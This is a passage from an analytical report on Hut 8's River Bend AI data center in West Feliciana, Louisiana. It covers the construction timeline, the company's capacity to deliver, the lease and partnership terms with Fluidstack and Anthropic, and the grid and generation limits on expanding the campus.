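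Hut 8 also changed the design. It added 45 MW of computing capacity and may have planned for a different type of chip from the GPUs in its parish application. In May, Genoot contrasted River Bend with Beacon Point, the company's Texas campus, where Nvidia is the design partner, and said the two showed that Hut 8 could build for different kinds of chips. Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, are the most likely candidate for River Bend because Google is guaranteeing the lease and Anthropic already uses them, but Hut 8 has not confirmed this. A different chip would require different racks, cooling and wiring, which would take months of new engineering.

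A new tenant and a new design are good reasons for a later date, but the November statement was still unrealistic. Hut 8 had no tenant and no signed design-build agreement, so it had little chance of opening a large AI data center about a year later. The December date is more credible because it came with a contractor and a customer, and Hut 8 has kept to it since.

### The state of the works

On Hut 8's August 2026 earnings call, Genoot said that crews had begun erecting structural steel in early June and expected to finish the building's foundations by the end of August. Several crews could then work at the same time instead of waiting for one another. Crews were also starting to pour the concrete ground floors of the main building and a yard for supporting equipment.

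This left eight to ten months before the first hall was due. In that time, crews have to enclose at least part of the building, install and connect the power and cooling equipment, and test it all together. The schedule is tight but possible, especially if the equipment is prefabricated and the first hall is only a small part of the campus. Testing is the biggest concern because it comes last, so earlier delays reduce the time left for it, and faults in a liquid-cooling system may not appear until the equipment runs at full load.

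Crews started work on the site in 2025, and the building's steel had been going up for four months when Genoot and Governor Jeff Landry attended the groundbreaking ceremony on 5 October 2026. Companies and politicians often hold such events when it suits them, and by October Hut 8 had a tenant, a funded project and a visible building to show. Dating the start of construction from the ceremony would wrongly suggest that Hut 8 is trying to deliver the first hall in under nine months.

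### Can Hut 8 deliver?

Hut 8 has never delivered a data center of this size, on this kind of schedule, for customers like these. Mark Eidelman, its head of investor relations, told Genoot in August that this was the concern he heard most from investors. Genoot replied that finishing River Bend and Beacon Point on time was the company's first priority, that one cautious schedule covered all the work, and that Hut 8 had repeatedly brought large sites into operation.

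In May, Genoot said Hut 8 had already built about a gigawatt of energy infrastructure without a general contractor. That experience should help with grid connections, electrical equipment and large crews, but it helps less with the data halls. A bitcoin mine that shuts down for an hour loses only an hour's income, so its owner can build it cheaply and with little backup. An AI data center needs dense liquid cooling and backup systems that work the first time. At River Bend, Hut 8 is relying on Jacobs and Vertiv for much of the expertise this requires.

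Genoot also said that the schedule included spare time. He did not say how much, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it remains.

Genoot also said in May that two of the company's main people had left in the third quarter of 2025 after an approach from an AI company, named in the call's transcript as xAI, and that he had stepped in to run operations more closely. A former management consultant with no previous experience in procurement was negotiating some of the largest equipment deals. Genoot said the prices and delivery times were among the best in the industry, and presented this as proof that talent matters more than experience. It may be, but it will not reassure investors who worry about a lack of experience.

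The company is also building at Beacon Point, where the first hall is due in the third quarter of 2027, just after River Bend's. In December 2026 Hut 8 (2026) announced another lease, worth $7.2 billion, and its first data center built in-house. River Bend has its own contractor and funding, so the new projects should not take away either, but they could compete for the attention of a fairly small management team.

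Hut 8 will probably finish the first phase because the money is in place, the tenant has good reason to want the space, and a major contractor is responsible for the work. The date is much less certain, and finishing the first hall in the third quarter of 2027 would not be surprising.

A delay should be visible in Hut 8's accounts. Its digital infrastructure business, which will collect the rent, brought in only $1.3 million in the first quarter of 2026. *Hut 8 revenue set for sharp AI infrastructure inflection* (Verma and Mohanty, 2026) reported that analysts expected $239 million for 2027 and $1.2 billion for 2028. If all of River Bend opened on 1 July 2027, it would earn about $188 million that year, so the 2027 forecast leaves little room for delays at either campus. If analysts cut that forecast in early 2027, it would suggest that they had begun to doubt the schedule. The results for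 the third quarter of 2027 will be a firmer test, because a hall that opened by June should have earned a full quarter's rent by then.

The size of the first hall matters as much as its date. Hut 8 has promised an "initial data hall" without giving its capacity, so the company could meet its target with a small fraction of the 245 MW. A small hall in June followed by months without another would be worse for the lenders than a large one in August. S&P gave the notes a positive outlook, and Genoot said the agency expected to raise the rating after construction. If S&P withdrew that outlook before the building was finished, the most likely reasons would be a delay or higher costs.

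## Plans to expand beyond the first phase

Hut 8 has leased 245 MW of computing at River Bend and hopes to add as much as 1,000 MW. It expects the expansion would make the campus one of the largest in the world, but it has not announced a power supply, a lease or financing for the expansion.

### The 2,295 MW partnership

On the day it announced the lease, Hut 8 announced a partnership with Anthropic and Fluidstack to build at least 245 MW and up to 2,295 MW of data centers for Anthropic. The range is wide because it combines three parts with very different levels of commitment (Hut 8, 2025).

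| Part | Size | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| First phase at River Bend | 245 MW of IT capacity | Signed 15-year lease, with 330 MW of utility capacity |
| Later phases at River Bend | Up to 1,000 MW of IT capacity | Right of first offer for the tenant, if the site gets more power |
| Other Hut 8 sites | Up to 1,050 MW, type of capacity not given | Hut 8 and Anthropic "may" study and develop it together |

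The signed lease accounts for only 11% of the maximum, and another 46% would be at sites other than River Bend.

The plan for other sites is especially tentative. Hut 8 and Anthropic can assess sites together before deciding whether to build, and they have not published a list of sites or any dates. Hut 8 has since leased all of its Beacon Point campus in Texas to a customer that Quartz (2026) described only as investment-grade, so it is unclear whether any of that capacity counts toward the 1,050 MW.

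When the companies announced the partnership, James Bradbury, Anthropic's head of compute, spoke of bringing capacity online by early 2027, which can only mean the first phase. He said Hut 8's ability to find and build sites gave Anthropic "runway", but he made no promises about later phases.

Hut 8 also described the 2,295 MW total as utility capacity in one line, but both River Bend figures in it are IT capacity, so the full partnership would need more power than that. At the first phase's ratio of utility to IT capacity, it would need about 2,700 MW if the 1,050 MW at other sites is utility capacity, and about 3,100 MW if it is IT capacity.

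### What the right of first offer means

A right of first offer gives a tenant the first chance to lease new space. If Hut 8 decided to build more at River Bend, it would have to approach Fluidstack before other customers. The two companies would normally have a fixed period to agree on terms. If they did not agree, Hut 8 could look elsewhere, though contracts often forbid a landlord from offering others better terms than those the first tenant turned down. Hut 8 has not published the deadline, the pricing rules or any such restriction.

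Fluidstack's right of first offer does not require it to lease anything, nor does it require Hut 8 to build anything or ask Entergy for more power. An option would give Fluidstack a much stronger claim, because it could demand space on terms agreed in advance. A right of first refusal would also be stronger, because Fluidstack could wait for a rival's offer and then match it. Landlords usually prefer a right of first offer because a right of first refusal tends to discourage rivals from bidding.

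The right is still useful to Fluidstack because it makes it harder for a competitor to take the neighboring buildings. Hut 8 gives up little by granting it while demand is strong, since it can go to other customers if Fluidstack offers too low a price.

Fluidstack holds the right, as Hut 8 said in the lease announcement and Fluidstack's lawyers confirmed in Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces $7 Billion Data Center Lease With Hut 8* (2025). 10/12 Industry Report's *Hut 8 lands a massive partnership for its West Feliciana data center* names Anthropic instead, probably because Hut 8 referred only to "the tenant" in the partnership announcement. Fluidstack could therefore lease the extra space for another customer, unless its contract with Anthropic prevents that.

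### How large could River Bend become?

In December 2025 the companies used "1,000 MW" for three different amounts. Hut 8 told investors that it could add up to 1,000 MW of utility capacity to the first 330 MW. Entergy, in an announcement it prepared with Hut 8 and the state, described growth to a total of 1,000 MW. Fluidstack's right covers up to 1,000 MW of additional IT capacity, which would need considerably more than 1,000 MW of utility capacity. The table converts each figure using the first phase's ratio of IT to utility capacity, which is 74%.

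| Meaning of "1,000 MW" | Added utility capacity | Total utility capacity | Added IT capacity | Total IT capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility capacity (Entergy and the state) | 670 MW | 1,000 MW | 497 MW | 742 MW |
| Additional utility capacity (Hut 8) | 1,000 MW | 1,330 MW | 742 MW | 987 MW |
| Additional IT capacity (Fluidstack's right) | 1,347 MW | 1,677 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,245 MW |

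Fluidstack's right is compatible with Hut 8's figure because the right caps how much capacity Hut 8 must offer Fluidstack first, and that cap can exceed what Hut 8 builds. If Hut 8 obtained another 1,000 MW of power, Fluidstack would have the first chance to lease all 742 MW of the resulting IT capacity.

Entergy's total conflicts with Hut 8's, possibly because part of Entergy's text was out of date. The company profile of Hut 8 at the end of Entergy's announcement lists 1,530 MW under development, including Louisiana. The profile in Hut 8's own announcement lists 1,230 MW under development elsewhere and 330 MW under construction at River Bend, for a total of 1,560 MW. The 30 MW difference matches the increase in River Bend's first phase from 300 MW to 330 MW. Entergy may also have been more cautious about how much power it could supply.

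Hut 8's figure better reflects the developer's hopes, especially since the company repeated it in August 2026. But Entergy, which would have to deliver the power, has not publicly agreed to supply either amount.

In Hut 8's mid-2026 reports, 1,330 MW means 330 MW at River Bend plus 1,000 MW at Beacon Point. It is easy to misread as a total for River Bend alone, which would reach the same figure if Hut 8 added 1,000 MW there. The matching IT capacity is 949 MW, of which 704 MW is in Texas. The company's total has since reached about 1,530 MW with an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease to an unnamed developer of advanced AI models. International Business Times' *Hut 8 Shares Jump* (2026) describes the deal as using power already connected to the grid. That capacity is almost certainly at Hut 8's bitcoin-mining sites outside Louisiana and does not affect River Bend.

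### What more power would require

Hut 8's warning to investors about transmission and generation limits deserves some weight because it is specific to expanding River Bend, unlike the general risks that companies usually list.

Hut 8 would have to submit a new request to Entergy for more power, and Entergy's engineers would study the grid again. Lines that can carry 330 MW to the site may not be able to carry 1,330 MW. Entergy would probably have to build or strengthen high-voltage lines, which can require acquiring land rights over many miles. The campus would also need more transformers and a larger substation.

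Finding enough generation could be harder. Another 1,000 MW would be roughly the output of the nearby River Bend nuclear station. The expanded campus could draw power equal to 5.5% of the generating capacity of Entergy's parent company, compared with 1.4% for the first phase. Entergy could fit the first phase into its existing plans, but it is unlikely to have another 1,000 MW to spare while other data centers are asking for power.

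Entergy has already planned new plants for a larger customer, Meta, which is building a data center in Richland Parish in northeast Louisiana. In autumn 2024, Entergy asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission to approve three gas-fired plants totaling about 2,260 MW and costing about $3.2 billion. The commission approved them about ten months later, in August 2025. Entergy planned to start running two of the plants in late 2028 and the third in 2029, so even the first would start about four years after the application.

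Each of those plants has a capacity of about 750 MW. Expanding River Bend to a total of 1,000 MW would take most of one plant's output, while Hut 8's larger plan would take the output of one and a third plants. At the price of the Meta plants, about $1.4 million per megawatt, 1,000 MW of generation would cost $1.4 billion. It would probably cost much more now because gas turbine prices have risen sharply.

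If Entergy applied for a new plant for River Bend at the start of 2027, the state's eight-month process could produce a decision by about September. Construction at the pace planned for Meta would take a little over three years, so the plant would start around the end of 2030. That date is optimistic unless Entergy has already ordered turbines, because manufacturers have long waiting lists. The eight-month process would save only about two months compared with Meta's case, because construction takes up most of the wait.

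Hut 8 would not need all the power at once. Entergy might be able to supply another 100 or 200 MW from existing plants or the wider market, perhaps on the condition that the campus cut its use when the grid is short of power. That extra power would support roughly 75 to 150 MW of IT capacity and could be available years before a new plant is built. A second phase of that size is much more likely before 2030 than the full 1,000 MW.

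Hut 8 could also generate power on the campus with gas turbines, engines or fuel cells, as some other developers have done to avoid waiting for the grid. It has not announced any plan to do so. It has some experience owning power plants, with four in Ontario. At River Bend it would need a large gas supply, air permits and spare machines to cover breakdowns, and the power would probably cost more than Entergy's. Noise from generators running all day would also be a more serious concern for neighbors than noise from diesel engines that run only in emergencies.

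### Is Hut 8 pursuing the expansion?

Hut 8 does not count the expansion in its pipeline. The capacity figures in its second-quarter 2026 results excluded 1,000 MW of possible expansion at River Bend, which still depended on more power (Hut 8, 2026). The company had also left the expansion out more than seven months earlier, in December 2025, when all 1,230 MW it listed as under development was in Texas and Illinois.

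The job figures the company gave WBRZ in July 2026 nevertheless covered two phases. The second may be the expansion, but the company could also have meant two stages of the current project, since its original plan had two buildings.

Hut 8 could expand at Beacon Point because it already had the power. In July 2026 the existing tenant leased another 352 MW of IT capacity there for 15 years, in a deal worth $9.8 billion, according to Quartz. The lease doubled the tenant's space and filled the campus. River Bend's tenant might also want more space, but Hut 8 has no additional power to offer it.

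Land is unlikely to be the main obstacle to expansion. The two buildings in the original plan would cover about 21 acres of the roughly 600-acre site if they were single-story. There should still be space for a second phase, even though roads, cooling equipment, substations and drainage take up much more room than the buildings.

Building another 742 MW of IT capacity would cost $6.7 billion to $8.2 billion, excluding substations and interest, based on Hut 8's estimate of $9 million to $11 million per megawatt. The April 2026 notes cover only the first phase, so the company would have to raise this money separately.

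The rent could support a great deal of borrowing. At the current rate, 742 MW would bring in about $21 billion over 15 years, three times the value of the existing lease. But lenders would be unlikely to rely only on Fluidstack's promise to pay, and Google's guarantee of the first-phase lease does not extend to new ones. Hut 8 would therefore need a new guarantee from Google or a tenant with a strong credit rating of its own.

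The clearest sign of a large expansion would be a request from Entergy to the commission for new power plants or major transmission lines. The filing may not name the customer, so readers would have to check the location of the new load. Hut 8 would probably also need the parish to approve more buildings, because its original application was for a 300 MW data center. If a smaller expansion didn't need a new power plant, the first sign could be more River Bend capacity in Hut 8's quarterly figures.
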